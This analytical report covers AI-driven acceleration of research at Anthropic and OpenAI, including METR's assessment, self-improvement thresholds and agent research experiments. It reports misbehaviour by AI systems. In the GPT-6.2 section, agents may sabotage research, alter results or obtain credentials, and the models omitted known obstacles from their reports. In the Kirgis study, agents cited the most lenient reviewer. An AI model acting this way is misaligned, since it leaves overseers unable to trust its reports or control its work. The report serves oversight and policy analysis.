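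A Claude judge may miss the same mistakes as the Claude agent, and users don't correct errors they don't notice. Both problems could make the 76% figure too high. They are less likely to explain the 50-point rise, unless the judge became more lenient or users became less careful over those six months. The tasks may also have changed as people learned what to give Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

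The training-code test controls the task much better. With each model release, Anthropic gives Claude the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

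This is strong evidence that Claude has improved at this kind of task, because the program and the scoring stayed the same. But it doesn't mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. As Anthropic points out, the possible gain depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with. Google's engineers had already tuned the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved, and the gain was only 23%. The comparison with a person is also less precise than the comparison between models. Anthropic gives the person's time but not Claude's, and a person with another week might get well past a fourfold speedup.

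Choosing what to do next is harder to test, since there is usually no agreed right answer. Anthropic found 129 moments in research sessions from January to March 2026 when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

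These were all cases where the researcher's choice was known to be flawed, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If flawed and strong choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of the flawed cases and 20% of the strong ones would win about 42% overall. Strong choices may well be more common than flawed ones, which would make the overall rate lower.

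The improvement between models is more informative, but each percentage is based on only 129 cases and has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Claude also did the judging, and it may rate suggestions that resemble its own more highly. Anthropic has separately let Claude agents run an entire safety research project, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

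### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Epoch AI devised the underlying scale to track the automation of AI research, because it found that the standard American database of occupations described the tasks too broadly. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the main levels. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, "collaborates", it can do large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a level 5 system would identify the problem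 itself, then develop, test and deploy the solution.

More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or above in August, and none was at level 5. "Leads" therefore allows for a good deal of human involvement. If a researcher decides that Anthropic needs a new test, tells Claude to build it and supervises the process, the work could still be level 4.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk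 and that there is no standard method.

The jump from 1% to 26% could also make the change look more abrupt than it was. If much of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved a large share of it to level 4 at once. The figures also depend on which tasks staff chose. Work records from July include jobs that staff took on because they took little effort with Claude, and Claude is especially likely to lead those.

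The index also doesn't measure research speed-up. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. If everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

Outside evaluators could at least check the levels that Claude assigned by rating a sample of the same tasks and seeing how often they agree with Claude. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have.

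## METR's outside measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

METR was already studying Anthropic's internal data, under a separate arrangement, when the company announced its plan for outside evaluators. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help probably accounts for most of the increase.

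Anthropic's own figures on code and staff time mostly concern research speed-up. METR looked mainly at acceleration, using the test scores of successive models.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller number. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, further gains get harder to find and progress depends partly on computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce a marked acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that the team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

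### Eleven weeks of access

METR got most of the data it asked for, including benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, records of how efficiently the company trained its models over the years, and the computing power it used for training. METR also saw staff numbers, code output, internal surveys, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. Its researchers interviewed about 15 key staff and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

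METR's usual evaluations are much narrower. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, partly to judge whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" Anthropic's research while it was developing the model. For the capability tests, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Such tests can show that a model is good at research tasks, but not how much Anthropic's researchers gain from it.

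METR does not take payment for its evaluations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information was a larger constraint on the November assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

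### From test scores to an acceleration figure

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Plot each model's score against its date, and the slope of the line through the points is the number of index points gained per year. The acceleration is the ratio of two slopes:

acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before October 2025)

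Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* illustrates METR's measure with invented numbers. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, progress is twice as fast. METR's result of 1.9 would mean a rise of 28.5 points a year in this example. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's more concrete comparison, that Anthropic made roughly as much benchmark progress over the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

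A ratio of 1.9 does not mean that the new models are 1.9 times as capable. The ratio also depends on the index's scale, because the calculation treats a point gained by a strong model as equal to a point gained by a weak one. There is no independent way to confirm that both points represent the same amount of progress.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It is wide because a single year contains few models, so one unusually good or bad result can change the line's slope. Suppose the line ran straight from the first model to the last, and the last score was three points too high. The true gain would then be 25.5 points instead of 28.5, and the acceleration would be 1.7 instead of 1.9.

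The figure varies further with the method. METR's different analyses give results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and the result is 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR's overall judgement of about 2 is therefore partly subjective. Its researchers disagreed among themselves, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

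The estimated acceleration depends as much on the baseline as on the recent scores. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In Thomas's example, if a more normal rate for those years was 20 points, a rise of 28.5 would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. In that case, Anthropic might have spent part of the past year catching up with its competitors. The lower result with other laboratories' models included would fit this explanation, but it could also mean that the other companies have sped up less.

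Including unreleased models raises METR's estimate. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, possibly a one-off, when Mythos appeared, with much the same rate of progress before and after. According to The Indian Express, METR also had data on three unreleased systems, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October. thezvi argues that these make the single-jump explanation untenable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, had put the acceleration at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

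A measure of how fast a company is progressing internally should include unreleased models, but all the models need to be dated the same way. If a company finishes training a model in September and releases it in December, dating it by the end of training places it three months earlier than dating it by release. Dating old models by release and new ones by the end of training would therefore make progress look faster than it was.

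The index also mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models may have improved less at vaguer work. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". METR also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes underestimated how quickly the models' practical effects were growing.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

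The ratio of slopes does not identify a cause. Todd's earlier analysis, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered chance, catching up with competitors and an unusually large increase in training compute as possible explanations for Anthropic's faster trend. METR is confident that it can exclude the last. Anthropic kept increasing its training compute, but that growth did not speed up in a way that could explain the faster improvement.

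METR estimates that AI use accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not a share of the research done by AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI use accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without the additional AI help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old pace. On these numbers, the help added since October 2025 makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without it.

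People still direct the research. Anthropic staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the doubling, if it is real, happened while people were still making the main advances in pre-training and reinforcement learning.

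Some of the evidence for the 80% estimate is public, but it is weak. Anthropic staff reported an average 12-fold productivity gain in informal Slack polls in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered them with little effort.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers Anthropic's earlier fourfold estimate. On one straightforward reading, the estimate means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to have no AI but employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were worth that much. Read the same way, a twelvefold figure would mean twelve hours of work in every hour,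 which is a much stronger claim.

If the average is a mean, a few large answers could also have raised it a lot. For example, if nine people say 5 and one says 75, the mean is 12. Outside Anthropic, the technical workers in METR's May survey (2026) thought AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, and expected that to rise only to 2.5 times by March 2027. They had access to weaker models and were estimating value rather than productivity, but the contrast is another reason to be cautious about the 12. The rise from 6 to 12 may be somewhat more informative, since it suggests that staff noticed a real difference between Mythos 5 and the newer model.

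### What the redactions hide

Readers can see the public models' scores and judge whether the line gets steeper, but they can't test the unreleased models or see most of the evidence METR relied on, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

thezvi infers that there is a stronger case behind the published one, and that METR could print only the part that Anthropic allowed. That may be right, but METR's own description of the missing evidence is more ambiguous. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another team with the same documents might have arrived at a different percentage.

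Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also called the material commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a method that speeds up Anthropic's research is commercially valuable and could also speed up a competitor's. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. But if its methods do double the pace of progress, publishing them could well speed up everyone else, which is what METR is worried about.

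Confidentiality matters most for the forecast. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or the computing power for experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. However, its understanding of these limits changed several times as more detailed information arrived, so it has little confidence in the conclusion. An outside specialist might be able to spot a mistake in the analysis, but Anthropic has removed it from the public version. (Whether faster progress would then keep feeding on itself is a further question.)

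### The research-compute objection

On 28 November, Tadepalli objected that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's gain. Research compute is separate from the training compute that METR excluded. A company can spend the same amount on its final training run while buying many more chips to test ideas and run its researchers' AI assistants. Better ideas then lead to better models, even if the researchers are no more productive.

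The objection uses a simple model of how research depends on people and computers:

pace of progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here means effective labour, which can grow when the company hires more researchers or when AI lets each of them do more. Kwa (2026) used the same Cobb-Douglas form to combine coding with other research work, and here it combines labour as a whole with compute. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling only labour raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because the additional researchers have to share the same computers.

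To get METR's figure of 1.9 from labour alone, solve

1.9 = (labour)^0.55

which gives labour = 1.9^(1/0.55), or about 3.2. Anthropic would need the equivalent of 3.2 times as many researchers. If research compute rises too, it needs far fewer:

| Increase in research compute | Increase in labour needed for a pace of 1.9 |
|---|---|
| none | 3.2 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
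| 3 times | 1.3 times |
| 4.2 times | none |

If labour and compute both rose 1.9-fold, as in the third row, the exponents assign 55% of the acceleration to labour and 45% to compute. AI could then account for at most 55%, and less if Anthropic had also been hiring faster than before. METR's 80% estimate would therefore be too high, though its more cautious statement, that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, might still be correct by a small margin.

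For METR's split to hold, AI would have to multiply the pace by 1.6, which takes about 2.4 times the labour under the formula. The remaining factor of 1.18 could come from about 1.4 times the research compute. The labour figure is close to Kwa's central estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Different baselines weaken this comparison, since Kwa compared code output from the second quarter of 2026 with work done before AI coding tools, whereas METR's baseline runs to October 2025. Still, METR's 80% is compatible with the formula, provided research compute did not grow much faster than before.

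The formula can also test the staff poll. If AI multiplied research labour by 12 across the company, progress would be 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast, even with no additional computers. That is above even the figure of 3 that METR would not find surprising. Either the staff overestimated, or their gains went into work that contributed little to better models, or both.

Anthropic's research compute was presumably also growing before October 2025, while progress stayed roughly steady. One explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so a company has to keep adding people and chips just to maintain its pace. If so, compute can explain the acceleration only if it grew faster than its earlier trend. Showing that Anthropic had twice as much compute in 2026 as in 2025 would not be enough, because its compute may also have doubled the year before.

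Todd points out that more revenue means more money for compute, and calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. But that is Anthropic's longer-term trend, and steady revenue growth does not by itself imply faster growth in research compute.

Part of the disagreement may also be about how to count the gains. If Anthropic doubles the number of chips that run Claude agents, and the agents complete twice as many experiments, the added chips are research compute, but they produce research labour. AI seems to have contributed little if the change is counted as compute, and nearly everything if it is counted as labour. Both descriptions are accurate, because the chips would have been no use for this purpose without a capable model to run on them. The objection is much stronger for chips that run experiments people designed,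 because Anthropic could have used those without any AI assistants.

METR did look at Anthropic's spending on agents and considered whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the company down, but found no such shortage. This fits METR's account, because researchers who get more done with AI can turn the extra work into progress only if they have enough computing power to run their experiments. It also fits Tadepalli's, because Anthropic may have avoided a shortage by buying so many chips. Data on how fast research compute grew before and after October 2025, divided between experiments and agents, would do much to show which account is right.

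### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The fear is that a company whose models speed up its own research might reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready. Whether research has sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 2, and how much of that comes from AI, therefore matters for Anthropic's own commitments.

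In its May review of the February Risk Report, METR had already judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion on this point. The staff survey was weak, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to fully automate it. METR's November findings describe roughly that situation, with people still in charge and the pace of research perhaps doubled.

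In its August Risk Report, Anthropic still did not believe that AI was doubling the speed of its research. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

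These findings are consistent. An early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become seriously dangerous, so a company can pass one while the immediate risk is still low. The criticism is that Anthropic may have passed the threshold without telling the public.

The published estimates rose quickly after that. Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7, and METR put it at 1.9. These figures don't establish a rising trend, because the first was a minimum and METR had data on models that the Haiku card left out. Both of the earlier figures also lie within METR's confidence interval.

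Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a stronger claim than the official review. She wrote that, based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". Anthropic was less definite in the filing for its share sale, where it warned that it may meet the threshold imminently.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are making different comparisons. METR's 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's current pace to its pace before October 2025, while the company's August statement compared its pace with what it would be without AI. Converting METR's figure to Anthropic's comparison requires removing the part of the acceleration that AI did not cause, then adding back the help AI was already giving before October 2025. METR's 80% estimate implies that the newer AI help makes progress 1.6 times as fast.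 If AI was already making research 1.25 times as fast before October 2025, the total effect is 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, but if it was making almost no difference then, the total is well below 2. The early-2025 studies of programmers don't settle which assumption is right for Anthropic, and Tadepalli's objection would also lower the 1.6.

So Cotra could be right about the threshold even if METR's central estimate is slightly too high. Anthropic's models could also have been improving twice as fast as before without making its August statement wrong. On the public evidence, AI seems more likely than not to be speeding up Anthropic's progress substantially, and the chance that the effect has reached a factor of 2 is close to even.

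McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stands against the policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. To be convincing, that analysis would need to include how quickly Anthropic's research compute has been growing, which the company may well consider too sensitive to publish.

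## Agents given research projects: OpenAI's claims and published tests

METR found that people at Anthropic were still directing the research. An AI system that could take a project from a question to a finished result would be a larger change, because a company could then run as many projects as its computers allowed. OpenAI says it has taken a step towards such a system, and other researchers have tested how far agents get with research projects.

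### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the deadlines for both goals in October 2025. OpenAI both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, and it does not give a success rate that an intern has to reach.

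The claim is fairly modest, because when a task is well defined, somebody has already decided what to investigate and roughly what an answer would look like. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been lower than the time people worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, model use came to more than $600 a day for the median researcher and more than $7,000 for the heaviest-using tenth.

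As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend an hour on something a person would finish in ten minutes, or the other way round. A researcher may also run four agents at once and use the work of only one.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They were also using Codex, the company's coding agent, more than before. But OpenAI also had much more computing power, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI help from the effect of more chips. METR had the same difficulty at Anthropic.

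The most convincing evidence that the agents help is that researchers now ask their colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not take those questions to another channel run by people. These changes are hard to dismiss as enthusiasm, because people rarely stop asking for help unless they can get it elsewhere.

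OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This fraction probably understates the agents' part in planning because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A decision to abandon an experiment may take one sentence, while the program that runs the experiment takes thousands of lines. Still, the result fits the company's account of who makes the decisions.

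Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post at the same time. He warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. This suggests that senior people at the company take the acceleration seriously, but it doesn't make the measurements more reliable.

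### How much help the intern needs

OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions, checking whether agents succeeded and estimating how long each task would have taken a person. It left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose across several task lengths from January to July 2026, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

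If people stepped in on more than half of the successes, the agents' rate of unaided success is less than half their overall success rate. For example, if agents succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks, they completed fewer than 30 without help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, as when a researcher adds a preference halfway through, so the agents might have managed a few more tasks alone. But these tasks take four to eight hours, at most a day's work, while the definition of the intern includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the longer tasks presumably need even more.

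This is all consistent with OpenAI's claim, which allows for human direction, and human interns need correction too. But it means the AI intern can't yet be relied on to finish a day's research alone.

Ramez Naam, the technology writer who put the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks at about sixteen minutes, reads the company's data as showing no growth in that horizon between January and July. This is compatible with the rising success rates, because a horizon is the length of task that agents complete at one chosen success rate, such as 80%. Suppose that in January agents succeeded at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks, and that by July the first rate was unchanged but the second had risen to 65%. The 80% horizon would be 15 minutes in both months, even though the agents had become considerably more useful for long tasks.

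The tasks may also have become harder. METR gives each model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and the company says they increasingly delegate higher-level and longer work. Sorting the tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two four-hour tasks can differ in how clear their instructions are. If researchers delegate vaguer work as agents improve, the measured horizon can stay flat while the agents get better.

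The success rates could also be biased upward, because OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person had to rescue it. The rates would therefore rise if researchers became better at steering the agents. Naam's reading is reasonable evidence that agents did not become dramatically more reliable at everyday research in those months, but weaker evidence that the underlying models did not improve.

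### The "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not, according to the card's finding as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it is deploying externally at this level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

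The threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's plan for handling severe risks. In the 2025 version, a model counts as High for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. That is a higher bar than an intern, but it still describes an assistant, so a model could meet it without completing a research project alone.

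The rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards meet this standard and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

According to thezvi, the card describes five tests of self-improvement ability. In one, the model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and must identify what went wrong. In another, it writes a kernel for an OpenAI chip that must run faster than a reference version and give the same output, much like AlphaEvolve's task at Google. The other three ask it to train a small language model in less time, to improve an already-trained model within a fixed budget, and to build machine-learning models that predict well on unseen data.

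These skills are useful for building a successor. But in each test someone else has set the goal, and there is a known answer or a number to improve, so the tests can't show whether Astra would pick a worthwhile experiment. thezvi thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company. He calls the improvement in training the small language model "a huge jump". But on OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, the gap between Astra and Sol is very small, even though only Astra is rated High.

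The card also warns that a research agent might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software, or give misleading accounts of experiments. Such work could look ordinary and cause no immediate damage, yet weaken the safety measures that OpenAI later relies on for a more capable model. Research agents may also have opportunities to obtain passwords or other credentials. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of its internal training and evaluation.

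According to the card, both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which makes the first of these risks more concrete. Even without any intent to deceive, this is a serious fault in a research assistant, because the person in charge often has little besides the report to judge the work by.

The next level up is Critical, which OpenAI says requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the two ways of reaching it. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company could sustain for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further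 development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

The second route corresponds to a fivefold acceleration. METR's central estimate is about twofold, but that is for a different company, Anthropic, and from a slightly later baseline. On this measure, the industry leaders may still be some way from Critical. The essay argues that both conditions would be met too late and that neither is easy to measure. It proposes stopping development once a model's 50% time horizon, as evaluated by an independent body, passes two months.

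An independent evaluator would be better than a company rating itself, but nobody could apply the proposed limit until someone had built longer tests. Two months of full-time work is roughly 330 hours, about twenty times the 16 hours above which METR considers its estimates unreliable.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared Claude agents with people on a research problem called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model then trains on those labels. The aim is to get the strong model to perform nearly as well as if all the labels had been correct. Safety researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which would put them in the position of the weak model.

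Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

The result is 0% if the strong model does no better than the weak model that taught it, and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60 on a test, and the strong model would score 80 if trained on correct labels. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, which in this example would be a score of 64.6. The agents recovered 97%, which would be a score of 79.4.

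The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour, which is cheap for research. But the people had far less time. If they worked eight hours a day for the seven days they spent on the problem, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. Two people are also a very small comparison group. Another pair might have found a better method, or closed most of the gap by continuing for a month.

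Even with those allowances, 97% is an impressive result. The agents came up with ideas, tested them and built on the ones that worked, which is much more than writing code to instructions. But Anthropic's researchers had chosen the problem and supplied the scoring method. An agent with a new idea could train the strong model, see how much of the gap the idea had closed, and try something else if the result was disappointing.

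The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are much larger than the ones in the experiment. This is a common risk when a search tries many methods and keeps the one that scores best, because part of the winner's advantage may come from peculiarities of the test models and questions, and that part disappears elsewhere. The AlphaEvolve team guarded against this risk by holding back half of its matrix shapes. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents solved the problem they were given, which turned out to be narrower than the one Anthropic wanted to solve.

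In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a study that gave automated researchers ten alignment failures, cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and used 28 human researchers for comparison. A larger study like this is less likely to be skewed by one lucky method or one unlucky pair of researchers. Having ten problems also makes it possible to see whether agents can handle different kinds of failure or have merely found one that suits them.

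### Two papers that the experts rejected

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without an automatic score. The team took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days to produce a complete paper, with $3,000 to spend on model use, credits for specialised chips, its own computer and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

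The team calls this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as the human authors but can't see their findings. Using unpublished work matters because an agent might otherwise find the answer online or remember it from training. The graders had also spent a long time on the question, so they were well placed to notice a weak argument.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticised the experimental design, the unsupported conclusions, the shallow treatment of earlier research and the writing. One reviewer, David Africa, called the prose "dense and heavily hedged" and the choice of methods bizarre. A separate run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, meant to check whether the problem was specific to Claude, gave similar results.

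The agents managed the engineering without help. They read the literature, set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. But they were bad at deciding which hypothesis deserved more computing time, noticing when an approach had failed, and judging whether the paper was good enough. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, so a shortage of time or money is unlikely to explain the failures.

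The team had told the agents to review their drafts using a second agent and several automatic reviewing tools. Across dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. According to R&D World, the agents mostly failed to fix these problems and kept pursuing unpromising directions. When the tools' verdicts differed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

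Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question, and they knew what a successful answer looked like. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so rejection alone would not show that the agents were worse than typical researchers, though scores of 1 and 2 are still low. Reviewers could better judge how far behind the agents are if they also graded some rejected human papers and did not know which papers came from agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July.

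### Why the score makes such a difference

The agents in the two experiments had similar engineering skills but got very different results, partly because bad ideas were easier to detect in one experiment than in the other. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an agent could test a bad idea with one training run, see a low score, and drop it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent could pursue a bad idea for days, because running more experiments gave it more material for the paper without showing that the idea was wrong.

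The comparison does not prove that the automatic score made the difference, because the projects also differed in other ways. Anthropic's agents had far more total working time, and a method that closes a gap may be easier to produce than a good conference paper. But the same division appears in OpenAI's data, where agents write code and fix broken experiments while people do nearly all the high-level planning. It also appears in Anthropic's finding that Claude models seldom beat a researcher who had already made a strong choice.

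The reviewing tools complicate this explanation because they gave the agents feedback, much of it correct. But differing reviews from several tools are easier to dismiss than a failed test. An agent still has to decide which criticism matters and whether to start again, which requires the same judgement the agents lacked in the first place.

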